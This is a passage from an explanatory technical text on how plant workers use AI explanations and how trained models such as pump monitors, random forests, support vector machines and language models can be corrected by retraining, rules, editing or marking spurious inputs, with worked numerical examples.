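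| Similar past cases | Has this happened before? | Very helpful, especially with logbook entries that suggest a solution |
| Context | Which other alarms are related? | Helpful, because it saves a manual search |
| Plain-language summary | What is the result in a sentence? | Developers added it after the evaluation |

"Counterfactual" here means the course that a healthy signal would have taken, whereas in research on explanation methods it means the smallest change that would have cleared the alarm. An operator can use this counterfactual without knowing anything about the model, and the other explanations on the dashboard also direct attention to the plant.

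Operators wanted the AI to alert them rather than act, so that they kept the final judgement. They also wanted to open the dashboard only when they needed it. Leaving the decision to operators is reasonable when a bad sensor and a failing bearing can produce the same alarm. An operator can send someone to check the sensor, whereas a system that acts by itself might stop a healthy machine.

ABB worked with the Swedish mining company Boliden on a dashboard for flotation, a process that separates minerals from crushed ore. Operators preferred an overview of the sensors to a list of models. They could use past episodes as a guide, but found it confusing when the dashboard drew the old trends over the current ones. Not everyone understood the band that showed how uncertain a forecast was. The guidebook still recommends showing uncertainty, because a forecast without it can mislead operators, but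 this advice is sound only if operators learn to read the band.

Operators also tended to turn evaluation sessions into discussions of the process, and the guidebook advises facilitators to steer them back to the model's output. Operators may do this because they value an explanation mainly for what it tells them about the plant.

### Inspectors who suggested a way to repair the model

Prodrive, a Dutch technology company, and Marantz-Electronics developed a prototype for inspecting electronic products, such as printed circuit boards. It pairs a heatmap, which marks the suspected defect, with a reference picture of a component that meets the standard. The users found the reference picture very helpful. An inspector has to know what the part should look like as well as where to look.

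These users were judging products, but they also suggested a way to improve the model. They reasoned that if a heatmap is unclear or marks the wrong place, the model may be misinterpreting the image, and developers could add that image to the training data. They also liked a plot that arranges images by similarity, because an image unlike the others stands out. This could help a developer notice drift, for example after the factory introduces a new product.

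The suggestion that inspectors forward images with odd heatmaps is promising because inspectors see many images a day and know what a defect looks like. But judging by the laboratory experiments, they would probably miss errors with plausible heatmaps and forward some images that the model handles well. The guidebook doesn't report whether retraining on the forwarded images reduces errors.

Inspectors also need information that heatmaps don't contain. According to the guidebook, this includes who labelled the training data, who developed the model and when it was last updated. At the waterworks, a technician who knew that the pump monitor predated the new pump design would have good reason to suspect drift at pump 12.

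### When workers treat the model and its explanation as one system

Designers regard a model and the method that explains it as two programs, either of which can be wrong. The EXPLAIN Project found that operators often don't make this distinction. The distinction matters for repair because an error in the model needs a different correction from an error in the explanation method.

Suppose the pump monitor correctly warns that a bearing is failing, based on the bearing's temperature, but a poorly configured explanation method attributes the warning to vibration. The technician checks the vibration, finds nothing unusual and reports a false alarm. If a developer accepts the report and retrains the model instead of fixing the explanation software, they could damage a model that was working.

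The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately. A plant could do the same with its fault reports by asking whether the machine had a fault and whether the explanation pointed to it. If a technician finds a failing bearing but the explanation pointed elsewhere, the developer should look at the explanation method first. If the machine had no fault, the developer can start with the sensor and the model.

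### Why feedback is slow to reach the model

A technician's findings can improve a model only if somebody uses them to change it. According to the guidebook, retraining a complex model can take hours or days, which makes feedback hard to implement. A technician who reports a false alarm on Monday morning may get the same alarm several more times before the new version is ready, and may reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless. The guidebook therefore advises developers to show users what their feedback has changed.

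Some plants also respond slowly. In the pulp mill the project studied, operators wait several hours to see the effect of adjusting the digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp. Other things may change in that time, so if operators follow a model's advice and the quality improves, they can't easily tell whether the advice was right.

Feedback can also be wrong. Operators with different levels of experience may label similar situations differently, so the guidebook suggests giving more weight to experienced people and having experts review the labels. Experience is a useful guide when people are judging the same evidence, but a junior technician who has opened pump 12 knows more about its bearing than a senior colleague who has only seen the alarm. The plant should therefore record who gave each label and how they reached it.

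One of the project's faster options is to filter out anomalies that resemble ones a user has already dismissed. This spares users repeated alerts without waiting for retraining, but it doesn't fix the cause of the false alarms. If pump 12's false alarm came from a sensor that reads 5°C high, a filter might also hide the alarm when the bearing really overheats.

### Can workers act on an attribution?

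Researchers often complain that attributions don't help people on the factory floor. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* calls attributions "rarely actionable for factory floor operators", and Pashami and colleagues write that feature importance rarely helps in practice with predictive maintenance. But the power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN project rated feature importance as the most helpful part of their dashboard.

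The complaint that attributions don't tell people what to change is common, but the evidence for it is limited. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* supports it by citing a review and describing a system that estimates how tired workers are. SHAP attributed the system's estimates mainly to the movement of a chest sensor and to maximum heart rate. This may be correct, but it doesn't tell a supervisor what to change. The survey contrasts such output with an instruction to lower a bench so that a worker reaches overhead less. Pashami and colleagues draw on their experience with vehicles, metro trains, steel mills and wind farms, but their position paper doesn't measure how often attributions help.

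The opinions probably differ because the inputs differ. In a power plant, an input is usually a sensor at a known place, so a field operator knows where to go when it gets a high score. A high score for heart rate doesn't identify a remedy in the same way, because fatigue might call for a break, a different task or a new bench. The complaint is therefore fair when workers can't connect the inputs to something they can inspect or change, but it doesn't apply to all attributions.

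The wind-farm rules that Pashami and colleagues present use inputs that are hard to connect to anything a technician can observe. Two of the rules, one for an oil leak and one for damage to a generator bearing, require a water temperature in the generator's protective circuit to have a kurtosis above 100, where kurtosis measures how prone a signal is to extreme values. The rules differ only in the margin factor of the generator's power output, which measures how far its peaks stand out. A margin factor between 15 and 25 indicates an oil leak, and one between 25 and 500 indicates a damaged bearing. A technician can't check either measure with a gauge. "Suspect an oil leak" would be much easier to act on, but it wouldn't show that a margin factor of 24.9 is very close to the range for bearing damage. In such cases, an explanation for technicians could name both faults and suggest which to check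 first.

Even an attribution that identifies the right sensor may be useful only under some operating conditions. Pashami and colleagues compared engine temperatures from heavy vehicles. The temperatures of a vehicle with a cylinder problem were clearly different from those of a healthy fleet under one set of operating conditions, but almost indistinguishable from them under another. A mechanic who sees that a model relied on engine temperature therefore needs to know how the vehicle was being driven.

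Counterfactuals propose a change, which can make them look more actionable than attributions, but the change may be useless, like blowing cold air on pump 12's sensor. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a car that uses too much fuel. A model that has learned that cars use little fuel when the engine is off might recommend turning off the engine while keeping the same speed. They contrast maintenance with a loan application, where the applicant succeeds as soon as the model's decision flips to "approve".

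Even when an attribution leads a worker to the right place, she still has to choose a repair. The power-plant prototype comes closest to covering both steps, because it shows where an anomaly is alongside similar past cases and logbook entries on how people dealt with them. This suggests that attributions are more useful as one part of a diagnosis than as the whole explanation. But the operators' ratings don't show that the combination leads to better repairs, since people can rate an explanation highly and still miss the fault, as most of Weber's participants did. A metro workshop could measure this more directly by comparing the share of trains that return with the same problem after repairs made with and without an explanation.

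Workers also need the authority and the means to act. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* argues that it is useless to tell operators how uncertain a system is if they can't do anything about it. It also cites a study that reviewed 60 papers and interviewed practitioners, and found systematic differences between how researchers describe trust, oversight and control and how people in industry experience them. A wind turbine repair may have to wait for a spare part, transport, a free crew and calm weather. An explanation that identifies the failing component several days early can help a maintenance manager plan for these, even if the technician would have found the component without it.

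## How can a trained model be changed, and how far does the change spread?

A repairer who knows why a model is wrong can often fix the problem without changing its parameters. The table lists the possible changes from least to most invasive, using the waterworks as the example.

| Change | What it requires | Who could make it | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | An independent measurement | Technician, process engineer | The correction outlasts the bad sensor |
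| Move the alarm threshold | Access to the alarm settings | Process engineer | Later warnings on every pump that shares the threshold |
| Add a rule around the model | Knowledge of the plant, and software that can apply the rule | Process engineer with a developer | The rule hides a real fault that meets its conditions |
| Retrain | Corrected records, training code | Developer, vendor | Any pump's output may change |
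| Edit the model | Access to the parameters, and a way to choose which to change | Developer, vendor | New errors on cases that use the altered parts |

It makes sense to try less invasive changes first. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes three language models that often repeated a question the user had already answered. The repetition stopped once the surrounding software included each model's previous question in its input, although it had looked like a fault in the models.

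### Correcting an input or moving the threshold

Suppose the temperature sensor on pump 12 reads 5°C high and the technician can't replace it until next week. Someone can subtract 5°C from each reading before the model receives it. The predicted probability of failure falls from 50% to 27%, and nothing changes for the other thirty-nine pumps. But if the technician later fits an accurate sensor and nobody removes the correction, the monitor may miss a real fault. A bearing at 79°C would reach the model as 74°C, so the predicted probability would be 45% instead of 69%, and there would be no alarm.

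Raising the alarm threshold from 50% to 60% affects every pump. In the three-parameter model, it raises the temperature that sets off the alarm by about 2°C, so a pump at 3 mm/s sets it off at 77°C instead of 75°C. If a failing bearing warms by 1°C a week, the warning comes two weeks later, which removes half of the month's notice the monitor is meant to give. A separate threshold for pump 12 would confine the delay to that pump.

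### Adding rules around the model

A rule can override a model's output under specified conditions. At the waterworks, for example, the software could send an alarm to an engineer instead of the control room when most of the vibration is at the compressor's running frequency. The model would still respond to the compressor's hum, but fewer people would act on its mistake.

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, show how much rules can achieve. Their method, LEGIBLE, improves a control policy, which here is a neural network that chooses one action after another. The network has learned by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. LEGIBLE works in three steps:

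1. Run the policy 600 times and extract if-then rules that describe what it does and what it avoids. LIME helps to select inputs that influenced its choices. In the video game *Pac-Man*, one rule was that the policy avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.
2. Extend each rule using knowledge of the task. Walls block movement in every direction, so the same rule should hold for east, south and west, even if the network learned it only for north.
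3. Run the policy again while enforcing each extended set of rules. Keep the sets that raise the reward, and combine them if they work well together.

Rules raised the average reward in all eleven test environments, which were six *Pac-Man* levels and five driving tasks. The biggest gain was on a highway task, where the reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8. The paper reports the largest gain as 273%, although these two averages imply about 303%. Training the highway networks for twice as long raised the reward only to 74.3. On a road intersection task, rules raised the reward only slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7.

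This is a favourable case for explanation, because the extracted rules pointed to something the network did well in one situation and badly in similar ones. It's less clear how much the explanation contributed. In three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules revealed weaknesses more often than the extended rules did. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, also point out that LEGIBLE was not compared with other explanation methods. They propose a benchmark in which an AI coding agent uses different explanation methods to repair broken control policies, and each method is scored by how well the repaired policy performs. One planned fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C high. They have not yet published results.

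LEGIBLE also needs a simulator, since testing each set of rules took 100 to 250 runs. A waterworks can't let pumps fail to test a rule, but it could replay old sensor readings through the monitor and the rule if it has kept the readings and knows which bearings failed.

### Retraining and forgetting

Retraining can remove a fault at its source if the developer has corrected the labels, filtered out the hum or collected data from the new pumps. She can train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the old one, which means continuing to train it from its current parameters. She can also penalise the model for using inputs that someone reviewing an explanation has marked as irrelevant.

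Fine-tuning a model only on new cases can ruin its performance on earlier ones. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the three-parameter pump model on one record, pump 12 at 3 mm/s and 75°C with a sound bearing. One step of training changes each weight by the step size × the error × that weight's input. The model's output was 0.5 and should have been 0, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.001, the weight on temperature falls by 0.001 × 0.5 × 75 = 0.0375, from 0.2 to 0.1625. The other two parameters hardly change.

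Pump 12's probability drops to 6%, as intended. But the probability for a pump with a failing bearing, at 5 mm/s and 78°C, also drops, from 93% to 42%, so its alarm no longer sounds. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to include old records in the new training, so that any training step that makes an old answer worse increases the error.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, measured how much a language model forgot while learning 1,000 corrected answers. When they trained it on one correction at a time, moving on once it had learned each, it ended up getting 96% of the last 200 right but only 51% of the first 200. When they went through all 1,000 repeatedly, it got 97–99% of every group right. The waterworks should therefore keep every corrected record and retrain the monitor on all of them, instead of fine-tuning it after each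 false alarm.

### Changing a random forest

A developer can change a forest by overwriting the values in its leaves. Suppose each of 300 trees outputs 0 or 1, and a healthy pump scores 0.70 because 210 trees output 1. To lower the score to 0.49, just below the alarm threshold, she must change the output of at least 63 of those trees to 0.

Other cases also reach each of the 63 altered leaves. Suppose 165 of the 300 trees vote for an alarm on a pump with a failing bearing, giving it a score of 0.55. If 20 of those trees use an altered leaf, the score falls to 145/300, or 0.48, and the alarm disappears. A case that reaches none of the altered leaves keeps the same score, so the developer can run the old records through the forest and list every case that the edit could affect.

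Correcting the data behind the leaves is usually safer than choosing their values by hand. *hi-RF* (2016) describes a quick method that passes the new data through the existing trees and recalculates the share of each outcome in every leaf. The comparisons in the trees stay the same, so if the new pump design needs a comparison at 80°C and no tree has one, new leaf values may not be enough.

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) presents a forest from which a developer can remove training cases, and proves that the result is the same as retraining from scratch on the remaining data. The program rebuilds only the parts of each tree whose structure has to change. To keep those parts small, it chooses some comparisons near the top of each tree at random, so they rarely depend on a single record. The waterworks could use this method to remove the precautionary bearing replacements that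 someone had recorded as failures.

A developer can also start from a requirement for the forest. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) repairs forests path by path so that different groups of people get favourable results at more equal rates. A plant might instead require an alarm for every pump above 90°C.

### Removing a case from a support vector machine

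The small support vector machine from earlier stored cases for three pumps. Pumps A and C had failed, and pump B was sound. Suppose pump C's readings turn out to belong to another machine, so the developer removes that case and retrains.

| | With pump C | Without pump C |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of pump A | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Weight of pump B | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Constant b | 0.34 | 0 |
| Result for pump 12 (3 mm/s, 75°C) | 0.09, alarm | 0, no alarm |
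| Result for a pump at 8 mm/s and 70°C | 0.34, alarm | Just below 0, no alarm |

Pump C contributed only 0.005 to pump 12's result, so deleting its term from the sum would not have cleared the alarm. The alarm clears because training rebalances the other weights and the constant b. At 3 mm/s, the border between alarm and no alarm moves only slightly, from 74.7°C to 75°C. The pump in the last row of the table vibrates so strongly that it resembles none of the stored cases. Its result therefore depends almost entirely on b and, more worryingly, it loses its alarm because of a record about a quite different pump.

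An exact update gets the same result without training from scratch. After training, every case is in one of three states:

- It is safely on the correct side of the border and has a weight of zero.
- It lies on the margin, where the output is exactly +1 or −1, and its weight is between zero and a fixed maximum.
- It is inside the margin or on the wrong side of the border, and its weight is at the maximum.

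To remove a case, a program gradually lowers its weight to zero, solving linear equations to find how b and the weights of the margin cases must change. The equations keep the outputs of the margin cases at +1 or −1, and keep the total weight of the failed pumps equal to that of the sound ones. If a case changes state, the program updates the equations and continues. Removing a case whose weight is already zero doesn't change the model. To add a case, the program raises its weight from zero until the case reaches the margin or the weight reaches the maximum.

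### Editing a neural network

A developer can sometimes edit a network with a mathematical guarantee. The two-unit pump network computed its score as h₁ − h₂ − 1. Suppose she changes only the three numbers in this last step, so that the score becomes a × h₁ − c × h₂ − d. The values of h₁ and h₂ for a given pump stay the same, which turns each requirement into a linear inequality. She wants pump 12, where h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, to score −0.5 or less. She also wants to keep the alarms for two failing pumps, one at 3 mm/s and 80°C and the other at 8 mm/s and 75°C:

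3a − 2c − d ≤ −0.5

8a − 7c − d ≥ 0

8a − d ≥ 0

Standard software can find numbers that satisfy all the inequalities or prove that none exist. One solution is a = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 1.9, which gives the three pumps scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 6.1. But the guarantee covers only the pumps on the list. A pump at 5 mm/s and 71°C, for example, loses its alarm because its score drops from 0 to −0.9.

The developer can extend the guarantee to a range of readings. As long as the same units stay on, the score changes at a constant rate with each reading, so she only has to check the corners of the range. In a large network, the units switch on and off in so many combinations that checking a wide range can take too long.

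Changing the last layer can't correct some faults. *HypoLoop* (2026), which describes a system that plans edits from test results, notes that such a change can shift a bias in the output, while an edit deeper in the network can change how it separates different conditions. If a sound pump and a failing pump produce the same h₁ and h₂, the model will give both the same output whatever the values of a, c and d.

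Locate-and-edit methods try to find the part of a language model that holds a fact and rewrite it. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) summarises the best-known one, ROME. In a step called causal tracing, ROME adds noise to the network's internal states so that the correct answer disappears, then restores the states one by one to see which bring the answer back. It then changes a single matrix of weights in one of the middle layers. A later version, MEMIT, can change thousands of facts at once.

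The arithmetic of a simplified edit shows how it can spread. The matrix W turns a list of numbers k, which represents the subject of the fact, into another list, Wk. To make it produce a new list m for that subject, the developer adds

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

For a different subject k′, the output changes by (m − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). If (k·k′)/(k·k) is 0.3, the output for k′ shifts by 30% of the change intended for k. ROME uses statistics from many subjects to reduce this overlap.

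### Does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

Locate-and-edit methods rest on the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer was involved, then edited the fact at different layers and compared the results.

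Tracing barely helped predict which edits would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict. But the finding also held for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to a rephrased question. When Hase and colleagues tried to erase or strengthen facts instead, tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer stores.

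Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which seemingly excellent evidence for where a behavior is located in a model was misleading. They wanted a language model to answer more truthfully. An established method had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Standard edits to these heads worked much better than the same kind of edits to random heads.

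Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any chosen set of heads. The best edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but the best edit to 16 random heads was often just as good. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of those edits were each enough on their own. The method for locating truthfulness had not rated any of those five heads highly.

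If the developer of the pump monitor edits a unit labelled "compressor hum" and the false alarms stop, she hasn't shown that the unit caused them.

The location of the training can still affect its side effects. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in 160 places, training each separately. Training almost any one of these places could teach the model the corrected answers. But corrections carried over best to rephrased questions when the training was in early layers, while training small parts of later layers best preserved the model's general abilities.

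The kind of location a method finds may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers in which a language model retrieves an athlete's sport, rather than the parts that turn this information into an answer. When they trained only those layers to give a different sport, the model chose the new answer on multiple-choice questions over 40% more often than when they trained other locations. Retraining on half of the original facts brought back as much as 63% of the others after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers.

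Results were less consistent in the 2026 experiments by Zavattari and colleagues, which concerned a behaviour instead of a fact. Five language models kept asking which item a user meant when only one item fitted the request. In each model, the researchers found an internal signal that controlled whether it asked or acted. Changing the signal as the model ran turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions, whereas changes in random directions had almost no effect.

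They then tried to make the correction permanent by training two copies of each model on the same corrected examples, one only in the layers around the signal and the other in all layers. Restricted training worked better in one model, where full training also stopped the model from asking many questions it should have asked. Full training worked better in three models, and the results for the fifth varied from run to run. The researchers had written down a rule to predict which models would benefit from restricted training, but both that rule and its replacement failed. For now, a developer has to try both kinds of training and compare the results.

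### How edits hold up in use

Model editing works less reliably than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama 2. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Most of the gap came from how earlier researchers had tested their edits. They had fed the model the correct words as it answered and stopped it at the length of the correct answer. Without this help, an edited model might give the right answer and then keep writing until the answer was wrong. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, for example, one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

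The methods also worked poorly when many edits were made in a row. In tests on three models, the average success rate after 1,000 successive edits was 40.5% for a fine-tuning method and only about 3% for the others. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) attributes this to small unintended changes that add up and later edits that can overwrite earlier ones. Repeated edits can also weaken safety-related behaviour, according to research cited in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026).

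Even an edit that works on a direct question may not change what the model treats as true. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on facts such as an actress's mother tongue. After MEMIT changed the answer from French to English, for example, they asked the model to complete both "her mother language is" and "her mother language is not". On one widely used dataset, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98% of the plain prompts but also to 69% of the negated ones. Another model, Qwen2.5, gave the new answer 93% of the time when asked directly, but was right only 37% of the time when asked to judge whether the new fact was true or false. On another of the four datasets, Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. A pump monitor could have a similar weakness if an edit cleared the alarm at exactly 75°C but not at 75.5°C.

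Some newer methods do much better. *SCAN* (2026), which locates facts more finely than earlier methods, reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* used ordinary training to fine-tune one part of a model on all the corrections together, and made 100,000 edits without damaging the model's general abilities.

All these editing results come from language models, which are so expensive to retrain that developers have a strong reason to edit them instead. The waterworks has much less reason to edit its monitor. If training on 2,000 maintenance records takes ten minutes, a developer can correct the records and retrain from scratch. Editing would make sense mainly if the original records were lost, or if the plant needed a temporary correction while technicians collected data from the new pumps.

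## Can people correct a model by correcting its explanations?

A technician who opens pump 12 and finds an undamaged bearing can report a false alarm. The developer then knows that the output was wrong, but not why. If the technician can also see that the monitor relied on the compressor's hum, she can add that the hum has nothing to do with bearings. Researchers have built software that turns this kind of remark into a change in the model, so people without training in machine learning can correct it.

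### Correcting the words in an email sorter

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each message, it displays the words that influenced the choice, with the most influential in the largest type. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count more towards one folder. The program explains its predictions and users correct the explanations, a process the researchers call explanatory debugging.

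The program uses a naive Bayes model, which multiplies together one probability for each word in a message. The probability of a word in the hockey folder is

P = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and Σ adds up all the words the model uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and three of those occurrences are "stanley". The probability of "stanley" is (1 + 3)/(10 + 90), or 4%. If a user drags the bar until p is 5, the probability becomes (5 + 3)/(14 + 90), or 7.7%, so the word is almost twice as strong as evidence for hockey. The change takes effect immediately, whereas users in the EXPLAIN project could wait hours or days for retraining.

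Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and had 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or leaves out ones that do. Each action raised the score by an average of 0.34 percentage points with explanations and 0.16 without, so people with explanations corrected the model about twice as efficiently. The final scores were 0.85 with explanations and 0.77 without.

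These scores come from a model that started with only ten words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had labelled an average of 182 messages, against the other group's 47, and the recalculation left out the users' changes to individual words. The result therefore shows how useful many labels are, not that explanations did harm. A waterworks can't get labels so quickly, because checking one alarm may mean opening a pump, so a correction that works with few labels would be more valuable there.

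Naive Bayes is also unusually easy to correct this way because each word contributes separately, so a user can predict what dragging a word's bar will do. In the pump network, the effect of temperature depends on vibration, so there is no single bar to drag.

### Penalising the use of a marked input

For neural networks, a developer can build the correction into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to minimise

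L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here n runs over the training cases, k over the possible answers and d over the inputs. The first term is the usual prediction error, where y_nk is 1 if k is the right answer for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to answer k. The second term uses the person's marks, with A_nd equal to 1 if she has marked input d as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when that input, x_nd, changes slightly, so the term is larger the more sensitive they are to marked inputs. The third term keeps the parameters θ_i small, a common precaution against fitting the training data too closely. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

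Suppose a simple version of the pump monitor was trained on 100 records, half of them failures. Its two yes-or-no inputs are b, which is 1 if the vibration is strong at the bearing's fault frequencies, and h, which is 1 if the recording contains the compressor's hum. The oldest pumps happened to stand beside the compressor, so the hum was correlated with failure. Training produced the score s = 2.2b + 2.2h − 2.2, which the monitor converts to a probability as before.

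| Bearing vibration | Hum | Records | Failures | Probability before correction | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 40 | 4 | 10% | 18% |
| Strong | No | 10 | 5 | 50% | 82% |
| Weak | Yes | 10 | 5 | 50% | 18% |
| Strong | Yes | 40 | 36 | 90% | 82% |

Pump 12 now stands beside a compressor and has weak bearing vibration, so it is in the third row and sets off the alarm. The correction takes four steps:

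1. The technician sees that the hum added 2.2 to the score and the bearing vibration added nothing.
2. She marks the hum as irrelevant, and the software applies her mark to all 100 records.
3. The software retrains the model with a penalty. To keep the arithmetic short, let the penalty be the square of the score's slope for the hum, which is 2.2² = 4.8. The average prediction error is 0.40, so the total is 5.2. Reducing the hum's weight to almost zero raises the error to 0.47 but removes nearly all of the penalty, so the total falls to about 0.5.
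4. The new score is about 3b − 1.5. Pump 12's probability drops to 18%, and the alarm clears.

The correction also helps other pumps. One with strong bearing vibration and no compressor nearby goes from 50% to 82%.

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in one corner of the training images, with a shade that gave away the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained without squares.

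*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test, using sensor curves from a high-speed press that makes metal parts. The network had to detect defective runs. The speed of the press doesn't affect quality, but it changes parts of the curve, and it differed between the normal and defective runs in the training data, so the network could use it to tell them apart. An expert identified the parts of the curve that vary with speed. Penalising the network for using these parts raised test accuracy from 66% to 78% when the researchers marked some of them, and to 82% when they marked all of them. A network trained on runs at a single speed reached 95%, so the correction removed only part of the problem. The gain from 78% to 82% is also smaller than the variation between repeated trainings of the network.

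The compressor's hum runs through the whole recording, so a technician can't mark it at a particular moment. Kraus and colleagues therefore also convert explanations into frequencies and let people mark those. They planted a steady artificial tone in a public fault-detection dataset and marked its frequency. Accuracy rose from 72% to 98% for one network and from 87% to 90% for another. People may need to mark only a small share of the recordings. When the planted cue occupied a stretch of time instead, marking 5% of the recordings raised accuracy from 74% to 88%, and marking all of them raised it to 93%.

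### Adding records that break the link

The penalty doesn't work on a random forest because the forest's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A developer can correct any kind of model by adding counterexamples, training cases in which the cue and the answer don't go together.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used explanations to correct a model that detects everyday objects in images. The model found 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people, but only 41.2% in images without them. The researchers' program hides one kind of object at a time and counts how often the model's answer changes. Hiding the people changed the answer in 63% of the images that contained both people and rackets. A user then only has to decide whether the model should rely on people to detect rackets. If not, the program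 adds or removes objects to make new training images in which rackets are no more likely to appear with people than without them.

The waterworks could do the same with sound. In the 100 pump records, 41 of the 50 failed pumps have the hum, compared with nine of the 50 working pumps. A program could filter the hum out of every recording that has it, mix it into every recording that doesn't, and keep both versions of each recording. Half the recordings in each group would then have the hum, so it would no longer predict failure. Retraining the model on all these recordings would give pump 12 the same 18% as the penalty did.

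Editing the recordings can introduce a new cue. The filter leaves a gap at the compressor's frequency, and 41 of the 50 filtered recordings come from failed pumps, so the model might learn to predict failure from the gap. Plumb and colleagues warn of the same problem with the grey boxes they use to hide objects. Where they can, they edit equal numbers of images with and without the target object. At the waterworks, the developer could also filter the quiet recordings, so that the gap appears equally often for failed and working pumps.

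The benefit varied widely. One model relied partly on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Counterexamples raised its score from 48.9 to 83.2 on test data where aeroplanes didn't help, while its score on ordinary images fell from 95.0 to 92.8. When the researchers corrected 29 patterns in the object detector, its score on test data where those patterns didn't help rose only from 46.2 to 47.3.

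A person can also state the correction as a rule, such as "if there is a hum and the bearing vibration is weak, the pump is sound", and a program can generate training records that follow it. Suppose one leaf of a forest contains the ten records in the third row of the pump table, and its value is 0.5 because five of those pumps failed. Adding 40 generated records of sound pumps lowers the value to 0.1. But this rule goes further than the technician, who marked the hum as irrelevant. It labels these pumps sound, although five of them failed. The developer should compare a rule with the real records before using it, and decide how many records to generate from it.

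### Switching off a named concept

The first part of a concept bottleneck model turns the input into scores for named concepts, such as "rough bearing" and "compressor hum", and the second part, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into an answer. A person can correct a concept's score in a single case, or switch the concept off permanently by setting its weight to zero.

Switching off a concept is rarely enough. If the technician sets the weight on the hum to zero in the original pump score, pump 12's score falls to 10%. But the score of a pump with both strong bearing vibration and the hum falls from 90% to 50%, because the weight on bearing vibration is still 2.2. Retraining raised that weight to 3 and the pump's score to 82%.

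In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ran six sessions in which computer-science graduate students removed misleading concepts from image models. Some models distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and were trained on photographs in which most waterbirds appeared against water. Others distinguished cats from dogs, and the misleading cue was whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. One type of model represented its concepts with image patches and the other with words. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

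| Concepts and task | Original model | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then retraining with the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

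The researchers' method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the removed concepts to find training cases that break the link, and gives them more weight. In the pump records, for example, half the pumps failed and half the recordings have the hum, so if the two were unrelated, 25 of the 100 records would be failures without the hum. There are only nine, so each gets a weight of 25/9, or about 2.8. There are 41 failures with the hum, so each gets 25/41, or about 0.6. CBDebug also pastes or blends the unwanted backgrounds into training images, mostly those with low weights.

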